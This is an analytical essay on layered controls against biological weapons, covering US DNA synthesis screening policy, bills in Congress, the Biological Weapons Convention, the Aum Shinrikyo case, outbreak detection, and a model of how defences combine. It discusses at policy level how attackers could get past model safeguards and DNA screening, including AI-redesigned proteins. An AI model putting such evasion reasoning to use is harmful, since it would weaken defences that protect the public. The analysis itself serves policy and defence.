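| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | The verified screener also reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Rules apply to the sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

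Independent testing is the most important change. A supplier that vouches for its own software may believe it works when it doesn't, and nobody finds out until a dangerous order gets through. NIST's simulated attacks should give the government a measurement of how often screening stops the orders it should stop, which few other controls on biological threats have.

The penalties apply to buyers and match those in the July research policy, from loss of funding to liability under the False Claims Act. The main pressure on suppliers is the prospect of losing customers who may buy only from certified companies.

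*Science* described the response of biosecurity experts as "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security News Wire. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* story, includes reactions from Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt. Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", as NTI notes. Esvelt, who also wants controls on research that identifies pandemic viruses, welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague and expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety staff.

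### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

The policy's largest gap is that it applies only to recipients of federal research money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found nothing in it to enforce this. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

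A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy doesn't apply to him directly. It affects him only if suppliers extend the same checks to all customers. Esvelt hopes they will, and if the large suppliers do, the policy could cover many more orders than it legally has to. But that depends on commercial decisions, and a later administration could change the policy without Congress's approval.

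Two bills would replace this indirect pressure with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the duty would cover every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, NIST would also set up a "sandbox" for trying out new biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing biosecurity powers and plan how to close the gaps.

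Sponsors introduced the House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). It is apparently the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and describes as narrower than Cotton's.

Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the combined law to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether the customer is American or foreign. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. Regular review would partly answer the objection that regulation cannot keep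 up with biotechnology, provided the department keeps to the schedule.

### What AI developers asked Congress to do

On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The head of Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The signatories wanted Congress to apply these requirements to synthesis equipment as well as orders.

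AI companies have an obvious interest in this. ChinaTalk observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and little of it on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the November policy also puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. A sceptic could therefore read the letter as the AI industry asking the government to regulate another industry.

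The DNA companies' signatures weaken that reading, although the companies have an interest too. Companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would end that advantage. In an interview with KBIA, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, made the same case for requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that follow the guidelines. She argued that screening would then become an advantage for suppliers rather than a burden.

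AI developers can support the letter and still consider rules on their own models necessary. In the same month, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public agency. Its proposal treated preparing society for biological and cyber threats as a second part of the same framework. Developers probably supported the letter because they do not expect their safeguards to stop every attempt, or to affect models that other companies release openly.

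### AI-redesigned proteins and the software update

Advances in AI can also make screening less reliable. Software that checks for similarity to known pathogens and toxins works best when an attacker copies an existing one. An AI tool can propose a protein with a different sequence that might still do the same thing.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a computer-based study published in *Science* in October 2025, found that existing screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. The study revealed a weakness in the software but did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous in reality. The companies that make the software wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

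Advances in AI can therefore reduce the share of dangerous orders that screening stops, even if suppliers screen exactly as before. An assessment of screening from 2020 would have overestimated how well it worked in 2025. This weakens the case for governments leaving AI alone and relying on physical controls, because those controls have to keep pace with AI.

But suppliers can fix flaws in their screening, while developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. When a supplier updates its screening software, the update applies to every later order, including orders for sequences designed with models downloaded years ago.

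The repair worked in 2025 partly because researchers found the weakness first and told the software companies privately. An attacker who found a weakness would keep it secret. Each supplier also has to install the update, and somebody has to pay for the next round of tests. The November policy assigns testing to NIST, and NTI wants Congress to explicitly include AI-designed sequences in that testing.

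Judging a sequence by what it does, as Ram describes, would address the weakness more directly than adding entries to a list. It is also harder, since biologists often cannot tell what an unfamiliar protein does without making it. Suppliers might refuse harmless designs because nobody can tell what they do.

### Suppliers outside the United States

Firms with about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. That figure measures how much DNA the firms can make, not how many attempts at misuse would reach them. A small supplier that doesn't screen could still fill a dangerous order.

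In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose targets based on the share of companies instead. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to secure DNA synthesis. By 2030 they want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed such tests, somebody who picked a company at random would have about a 72% chance of facing a check that worked.

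An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen would order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which supplier might let an order through. Certification makes this difficult, because grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else can then work out which are not. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

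No country can impose such a law on the whole market. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and ChinaTalk reports that the country has no mandatory national screening system. Some large Chinese companies do screen. BGI joined the IGSC in 2017, and GenScript is also a member. Chinese experts have worked with IBBIS, an international non-profit that provides free screening software and promotes common standards. A few provisions of China's Biosecurity Law could support a screening requirement, though the law does not clearly impose one.

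ChinaTalk argues that China may need screening even more than the United States does. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, and those models score about as well as Western ones on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but have weaker safeguards. A government with little control over models has more reason to control DNA synthesis, the step that follows. China already verifies the identity of most of its population for other purposes, which could make customer checks easier.

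Screening is also easier to agree on than most arms control. Countries that give up weapons need to verify what their rivals do, because they may be worse off if a rival cheats. But screening DNA orders reduces a country's own risk of an epidemic even if no other country does it. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that the United States and China adopt screening separately and show each other what they have done, which would not need a treaty.

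In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) discusses the American shift from voluntary screening to law alongside parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins notes that American rules on market access may lead suppliers worldwide to adopt screening in practice, through economic incentives instead of multilateral diplomacy. If the United States allowed only suppliers that screen to sell to its customers, a foreign company would have to screen or give up that business. Once it had a screening system, it might use it for all its customers. The incentive has no effect on suppliers that never sell to Americans, and an attacker abroad would be most likely to use those suppliers.

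### Benchtop machines

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesiser does not have to send its sequences to an outside supplier, so the check has to happen inside the machine. The November policy therefore requires the machine to get authorisation from a verified screener for each job, and allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified.

This applies to new machines. Gronvall told *Science* that many older ones are already in laboratories and could be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but 王 reports that it does not require them to. S. 3741 and NTI's proposed law impose duties on sellers, so they would also have little effect on machines already sold. The problem is similar to that of open-weight models, except that machines eventually wear out and can't be copied like files.

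How much this matters now depends on what the machines can make. ChinaTalk considers them "not yet magic pathogen printers" because large suppliers still have an advantage in cost and sequence length. That is reassuring only for now. Regulators have good reason to act before the machines improve, because a rule that starts while few laboratories own capable machines will cover most of those bought later.

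### Material from other sources

Screening cannot prevent an attack that needs no synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and a person with access to a laboratory's stocks may already have the pathogen. Screening also does little to prevent accidents.

None of the proposed screening laws would close these routes, nor should they be expected to. Licensing laboratories that hold listed agents covers some of these routes. The review of federal powers in S. 3741 comes closest to a solution, because it would require officials to look for dangers that no agency currently oversees and plan how to address them. But officials would have to stay within existing law, so Congress might still need to act on what they found.

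### False alarms

Many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones because related organisms share much of their DNA. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Examining those 1,000 orders at an hour each would take one employee about half a year, even if none of the 100,000 orders was malicious.

Gronvall told KBIA that the price of synthetic genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly the same. Software can handle most orders, but when a sequence is a near match, a highly paid specialist has to work out what it is and whether the customer may have it. Screening therefore makes up a growing share of the price. ChinaTalk expects AI to lower the cost of customer checks, which could offset some of that growth.

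The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt certain sequences that matched a sequence of concern but posed no known danger. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain one list and one method for everyone, so one supplier should no longer accept an order that another refuses. But a mistake on a national list would affect every certified supplier at once, and scientists would need a quick way to have it corrected. The sandbox in S. 3741 could help by letting NIST test new screening tools before suppliers have to rely on them.

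Supporters point out that a short delay in ordering DNA hardly affects when a drug is finished, because ordering takes days and development takes years. This is true for a drug company, but less so for a student whose project depends on one delivery. Monrad and colleagues include cheap, easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030, which suggests that they see the burden on science as a real constraint.

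The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that every £1 the UK spends on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, according to ChinaTalk. That figure depends on how often people would attempt an attack with synthetic DNA, which nobody knows. But screening costs little compared with a pandemic, so it could be worth paying for even if it rarely prevented one.

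## Laws against misuse and defences after release

Criminal law still applies to someone who steals a pathogen instead of ordering DNA, or who runs a downloaded AI model without needing its developer's permission. Supporters of the most downstream approach want governments to prevent and punish harmful acts and leave general technology alone. Biological weapons are a good test of this approach because nearly every country already bans them, and the ban depends mainly on what a person intends to do with an agent.

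### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 member states in its guide *Biological Weapons Convention*. Egypt, Israel and Syria have not joined, according to Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification (UNODA reproduces the wording). The treaty has no list of forbidden pathogens and instead uses what specialists call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the treaty prohibits everything it covers unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent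 with that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a small stock of anthrax, but it would break the rule if it grew far more than it needed for vaccine work.

The ban in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is worded broadly enough to cover a weapon made from an AI-designed genome, which its negotiators could not have foreseen. It also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

The Convention's history is evidence against regulating use alone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which left states free to develop and stockpile them, and several did. The Convention extended the ban to development and possession. But it did not restrict biology in general, and it commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

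### A treaty without inspectors

Inspectors can measure a country's plutonium, but much of the equipment for making a biological weapon also makes vaccines, so finding it doesn't show what its owner intends. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no formal system of verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such request in 2022, with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

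The Soviet Union exploited the lack of verification from the start. Its Biopreparat programme employed tens of thousands of people under the guise of civilian research, and *Blurred lines* (Anand, 2025) notes that the government hid the programme's extent for decades. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the victims' movements and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, as the Hindustan Times recounts. The release was an accident, but it came from a weapons programme the treaty had already banned.

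In the 1990s, negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Members set up a new working group that decides by consensus in 2022. Procedural deadlock kept it from adopting a substantive report in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. By late August 2026, delegations had agreed 93.5% of a draft report, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and only one session remained, due on 7–11 December. Even if the group succeeds, inspections are years away, because members expect to hand verification to another working group after their 2027 review conference.

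CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared. That is plausible, since few governments would now admit to wanting such weapons. But the weapons are also unwieldy and imprecise for military use, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed.

### The American statute

The Convention binds states and requires each to prohibit biological weapons on its own territory. The United States did so in a 1990 law, now section 175 of the federal criminal code. According to GovInfo's text of the US Code, the main offence is knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

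Until 2001 prosecutors had to prove this hostile purpose. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by misrepresenting his laboratory. Possessing them was not in itself a crime, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The case helped persuade Congress in 1996 to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. In 2001, after the anthrax letters, Congress added to section 175 the lesser offence of possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. It carries a maximum of ten years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that the owner planned an attack.

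In the same year, Congress added Section 175b, which makes it a crime for certain people, such as convicted felons, to possess anything on the select agent list, whatever their purpose.

| Case | Ban by purpose (section 175) | Ban by list (section 175b) |
|---|---|---|
| A registered scientist keeps anthrax for vaccine research | Lawful | Lawful |
| The scientist starts keeping it for an attack | Crime | No offence |
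| A convicted felon keeps a listed agent out of curiosity | Crime if no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies it | Crime |
| A group makes an unlisted virus as a weapon | Crime | No offence |

A ban based on purpose lets honest researchers work with dangerous agents and covers new weapons automatically, but the authorities have to find out what people intend. A list of regulated agents, such as the Select Agent Program's, is easier to enforce, but it misses agents that its drafters did not foresee and restricts people who mean no harm.

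Neither ban applies to an AI model, because a model is not a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system. Another federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends violence or knows that the student does. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people has no such intention or knowledge.

### The case for regulating use

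Supporters of use-based rules see that as the right result. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon. Lawmakers do not respond to a hammer attack by regulating how factories make hammers. The firm also argues that complicated rules on developing models burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, takes the same position.

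In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that governments should enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and similar conduct, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short. He opposes bans on open-source models and superintelligence, partly because China and other rivals would not follow them.

For biological weapons, this approach has an advantage over rules on models. Section 175 applies whether an attacker uses Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or a library book. It needs no compute threshold and puts no burden on a student who asks a chatbot about viruses.

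But the hammer is a poor comparison for a technology that might help cause a catastrophe. Someone with a hammer can kill only a few people before others stop him, so society can wait for the crime before acting. By contrast, governments regulate the manufacture and sale of explosives, and they control plutonium before anyone misuses it.

Use-based rules can also be broader than their supporters suggest. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, points to the argument that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more activity. For example, a rule on using AI in medicine affects every hospital, while a rule on frontier models affects a few developers. This objection is weaker against a law confined to weapons, which hardly affects ordinary users.

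In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise the American habit of regulating new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare the result to software patched so often that programmers can no longer improve it, and they want a new expert agency with power to require safety tests. Section 175 is less open to this criticism than most old laws, because Congress wrote it for biological weapons. But it does not cover how carefully a developer should test or guard a model.

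Some proposals start from harm but assign duties to more than the person who causes it. *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (Homeland Security Newswire) proposes starting with the interests that need protection, such as safety and privacy, and then assigning duties across systems, organisations and people. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly favours regulating the whole chain of risk for a given use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argue for regulating companies rather than uses or models.

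### Deterrence and liability in a catastrophe

Punishment deters only people who expect to suffer it. Someone who plans to die in the attack, or believes the world is about to end, has little reason to fear prison.

Deterrence also depends on finding the attacker. After the anthrax letters, the FBI took almost seven years to publicly identify its suspect, Bruce Ivins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, believes that methods of tracing attacks have improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next one. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the commission also warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods.

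Liability, the duty to compensate victims, targets companies, which usually care about losing money. In theory, a developer that has to pay for the harm it carelessly contributes to will spend the right amount on preventing it. This fails if the compensation owed exceeds everything the company owns.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an equally costly epidemic, the expected loss to society is $1.6 billion a year. The owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

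Mandatory insurance would help a little, though no insurer could cover $16 trillion either. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have money. Victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference, and researchers struggle to show this even in controlled trials. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, the developer would have no record of the conversation.

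Convicting an attacker cannot undo an epidemic. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, yet the anthrax letters put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. With a contagious agent, the number of victims would keep growing even after the police had arrested everyone involved.

### Acting before the harm

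Supporters of the downstream approach can point out that the police do not have to wait for a release. Section 175 also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains, so an agreement to make a weapon can be a crime long before anyone has made one. The maximum penalty for these offences is also life imprisonment.

Such laws have worked against some plots. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who was making the toxin ricin, before he hurt anyone. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even the worst outcome would have been much smaller than an epidemic.

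This reply also shows how much the downstream approach relies on controls nearer the middle of the chain, because investigators need someone to notice the suspicious purchase. Under the November 2026 screening policy, that could be a DNA supplier, whose verified software reports flagged orders to the FBI. It could also be an AI developer that monitors its users. According to Fakti.bg, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked many attempts to use its models for possible biological weapons research, some involving bird flu variants that spread more easily among mammals. A government that left AI developers and DNA suppliers entirely alone would have fewer such warnings to act on.

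The warnings are also hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged that the research it blocked could serve medicine as well as military purposes. If the police investigated every such request, they would question many honest virologists. A lone attacker who runs an open model on his own computer might produce no warning, and he has no accomplices to inform on him.

### What the police missed about Aum Shinrikyo

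Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that tried to make biological weapons for mass murder. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. From 1990, his followers tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died in these attacks.

Japan made it a crime to develop biological weapons when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982, so Aum's programme was illegal from the start, but the police missed it for about five years. Aum gained legal recognition as a religious organisation in 1989, which made the authorities reluctant to pursue it. Later that year, members murdered a lawyer who was working against the cult, along with his wife and baby son, and the police did not solve the case until 1995.

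In 1993 residents of the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a foul smell from a building belonging to the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult refused to let health officials inspect the inside, and the officials took a sample of fluid from the outside. Scientists identified anthrax in it years later. In June 1994 the cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By the end of that year investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's main compound. They planned large raids for 22 March 1995, but the cult expected them and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

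The biological attacks failed because of the cult's own mistakes. Its anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and practically harmless to people, and the cult failed to produce botulinum toxin. Policing played no part in the outcome. If a better-informed group had made the same attempts, the first sign of an attack would probably have been patients in hospital.

The threat of punishment did not stop the cult either. Japanese law allowed the death penalty for murder throughout the cult's existence, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018. But the case does not show that policing can never work, because detectives had several chances to investigate the cult thoroughly before 1995. Today's police would probably take a report like the one from Kameido more seriously.

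### Early detection

If every earlier control fails, the number of deaths depends on how quickly people notice the outbreak and how well they can slow it. The Frontier Model Forum considers measures for detecting and slowing outbreaks especially important as capable models spread. These measures help regardless of how an attacker got the agent. They also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, because a virus spreads in the same way whatever its source. Since natural outbreaks happen regularly, spending on these measures is easier to justify than spending on a control against deliberate attacks alone.

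Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If the number of cases doubles every week, health officials who notice an outbreak three weeks earlier face an eighth as many cases.

Testing sewage can help detect an outbreak early, since many infected people shed traces of a virus before they see a doctor or without ever feeling ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national wastewater surveillance system in September 2020. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 sampling sites covering over 100 million people. Most of the tests check for particular known pathogens, so they could miss a new or heavily engineered one. Laboratories can avoid this by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, but that costs more, and a rare virus is hard to find among everything else in sewage. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the start-up Radical Numerics says it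 has built an AI model that recognises natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

Detection also helps against agents that do not spread between people. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in someone who has inhaled the spores, but they work much better before symptoms appear.

### Vaccines, respirators and indoor air

Regulators authorised the first fully trialled COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic threat, and sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. It supports prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that developers would only have to adapt one to a new virus in the same family. A modelling study in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024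 estimated that having vaccines within 100 days, followed by the same rollout, would have prevented about eight million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021.

The target is ambitious, and political support for it is uneven. In August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines faster than any other type. An attacker could also choose or design an agent that existing vaccine methods work poorly against.

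An epidemic can grow large even in 100 days. If new cases doubled every week, one case would lead to about 16,000 new cases a week after 14 weeks. Other measures have to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

Respirators, which are close-fitting masks, filter out particles whatever pathogen they carry, so a stockpile is useful from the first day of an outbreak, even before anyone has identified the virus. Reusable respirators are particularly suitable for nurses, power-station staff and others who have to keep working, because one mask can last for months. Respirators protect only people who have one that fits and wear it.

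Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring such effort from them. Ventilation replaces stale air, filters remove infectious particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate pathogens in the air. In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of virus that people breathe in from across the room, but it helps much less when two people are talking face to face.

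Partial protection can make a large difference. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about 59,000 new cases. If cleaner air halved transmission, each person would infect 1.5 others and the tenth round would produce about 58 new cases, though the outbreak would still be growing. If respirators then halved transmission again, each person would infect 0.75 others and the outbreak would shrink.

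These defences barely hinder legitimate research, since they do not require anyone to withhold data, refuse a customer or delay an experiment. They do need money and upkeep, and governments tend to lose interest between epidemics. Respirators and clean indoor air also do not protect wheat or cattle, so a country that worries about attacks on its food supply needs separate surveillance and vaccines for farms.

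## How controls at several stages combine

In the earlier example of an outbreak, cleaner air and respirators each halved transmission, so together they cut it to a quarter. Controls that act before release also combine by multiplication. If officials knew the coverage and stopping rate of each control, they could estimate how many attempts would get past all of them:

attempts that get through = N × (1 − c₁s₁) × (1 − c₂s₂) × (1 − c₃s₃) × …

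N is the number of attempts, c is a control's coverage and s is its stopping rate. The prescription rule in the painkiller example blocked 30 of 100 attempts, so it would multiply the total by 0.7.

The formula assumes the controls act independently, meaning someone who gets past one is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. This is often untrue of real attackers, but the simple case still helps show what each change does.

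### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 attempts would succeed without any controls, and that each control covers every attempt that reaches it. Safeguards on AI models stop 50% of the attempts, leaving 50. DNA synthesis screening stops 80% of those, leaving 10, and the police stop 30% of those, leaving 7.

| Situation | Calculation | Attempts that get through |
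|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 7 |
| A quarter of attempts avoid screening | 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 14 |
| A quarter avoid screening, which stops everyone else | 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.7 | 8.75 |
| Nobody avoids screening, but it stops only 50% of those who got past the model safeguards | 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 17.5 |
| Better models triple the number of attempts | 300 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 21 |

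In this simple model, whether a control acts early or late matters only if its position changes its coverage or stopping rate, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. The number of attacks that a control prevents does depend on the other controls. Model safeguards prevent 50 attacks if they are the only control, but only 7 if screening and the police are also at work, because those two alone would let only 14 through. Better physical controls therefore leave fewer attacks for model safeguards to prevent, and vice versa.

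The 50% figure for model safeguards is high, because safeguards can remove only the uplift that models give attackers. If models multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.4, even perfect safeguards would stop only 29% of attacks, so 10 attempts would get through instead of 7.

When a quarter of attempts avoid screening, the number that get through doubles from 7 to 14. Perfect screening software would reduce that to 8.75, but closing the bypass would reduce it to 7 with no improvement in the software. In general, if either coverage or the stopping rate could be raised to 100%, raising the lower one stops more attempts. For DNA synthesis, that could mean spending money on suppliers that don't screen before improving the software of those that do.

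The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. If half of the attackers ran a downloaded model without safeguards, the safeguards on closed models would stop 25% of attempts instead of 50%, and 10.5 attempts would get through. Real coverage can be far lower for specialised biological models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites a report on more than 1,100 such models that found fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. This figure is a share of models, not of attempts, but it suggests that better safeguards on those few models would make little difference overall.

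If the number of attempts triples, the danger triples too, even if every control works as well as before. To bring the total back from 21 to 7, screening would have to stop about 93% of attempts instead of 80%. This is one reason that planning for physical controls should take AI models into account. If AI models lead more people to believe an attack is feasible, DNA suppliers and the police will have to deal with more attempts.

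Defences after release reduce the harm from each attack rather than the number of attacks, so they do not appear in the formula. Halving the average deaths per attack lowers the expected death toll as much as halving the number of attacks that get through.

### When the same people get past every control

Suppose screening stops 80% of typical attempts in officials' tests. The people who get past the model safeguards may be more skilled than most, and may know enough to manage without a model or to disguise their requests. If screening stops only half of their 35 attempts, 17.5 get through, compared with the 7 predicted by assuming that the two controls work independently.

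Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, analyse this problem for computer systems that use more than one program to detect intruders. They write the chance that two defences both miss an attack as:

(average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two defences tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if they fail independently, positive if they share weaknesses, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

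Suppose 50 of the 100 attackers are novices and 50 are trained biologists. Model safeguards miss 20% of the novices and 80% of the biologists, or 50% overall. Screening misses 5% of the novices and 35% of the biologists, or 20% overall. If the two controls failed independently, 10 attackers would get past both. Instead, 14.5 do, almost all of them biologists, because both controls miss biologists more often than novices. If screening missed 35% of the novices and 5% of the biologists, it would still miss 20% overall, but only 5.5 attackers would get past both controls.

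Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. They say claims that defences fail independently are "rarely (if ever) correct". But they also report experiments in which separately written versions of a program tended to fail together, yet were still much more reliable in combination than alone. Correlated failures make a second control less valuable, but it adds nothing only if both controls miss exactly the same attacks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) make this last point about methods for keeping AI systems themselves safe.

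Several biological controls share this weakness. An AI developer that vets its users and a DNA supplier that checks its customers both look for a real institution and a plausible purpose, so an insider is likely to pass both checks. Screening the ordered sequence adds more protection against an insider because it examines the DNA rather than the person's credentials. Colleagues who notice worrying behaviour can provide another kind of evidence.

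A failure at one stage can also weaken a later control. *Toward relational biosecurity* points out that screening software is less likely to recognise AI-designed sequences. An attacker who gets past the controls on design tools may therefore also have a better chance of getting past screening at the DNA supplier. The evidence so far is less alarming, though. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the redesigned proteins researchers tested in the laboratory were not active enough.

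CSET describes proposals for a central system to verify customers across the life sciences. Such a system would spare each company the work and could reveal a worrying pattern in purchases that look harmless separately. But if every company relied on it, a false identity that passed its checks once would work at all of them. Companies could reduce that danger by sharing warnings while still making some checks of their own.

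Extra layers can also do harm. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a 2025 forum post, warns that each one makes the system harder to understand and adds interactions that an attacker might exploit. A more ordinary risk in biology is that AI developers and DNA suppliers each relax their safeguards because they expect the other to catch the attacker.

### Attackers who change their route

The formula also treats coverage as a fixed number, although attackers can choose their route after seeing the defences. A computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security built in 2006 to assess the risk from 28 biological agents had the same problem. It was an event tree, which divides an attack into a sequence of steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' decisions.

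The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* argues that event trees alone are not enough for this purpose. Fixed probabilities suit natural disasters but not terrorist attacks, because terrorists adjust their plans to exploit weak defences. The Council concluded that the probability of an attacker choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the department to correct this and other faults in the model before basing decisions on it.

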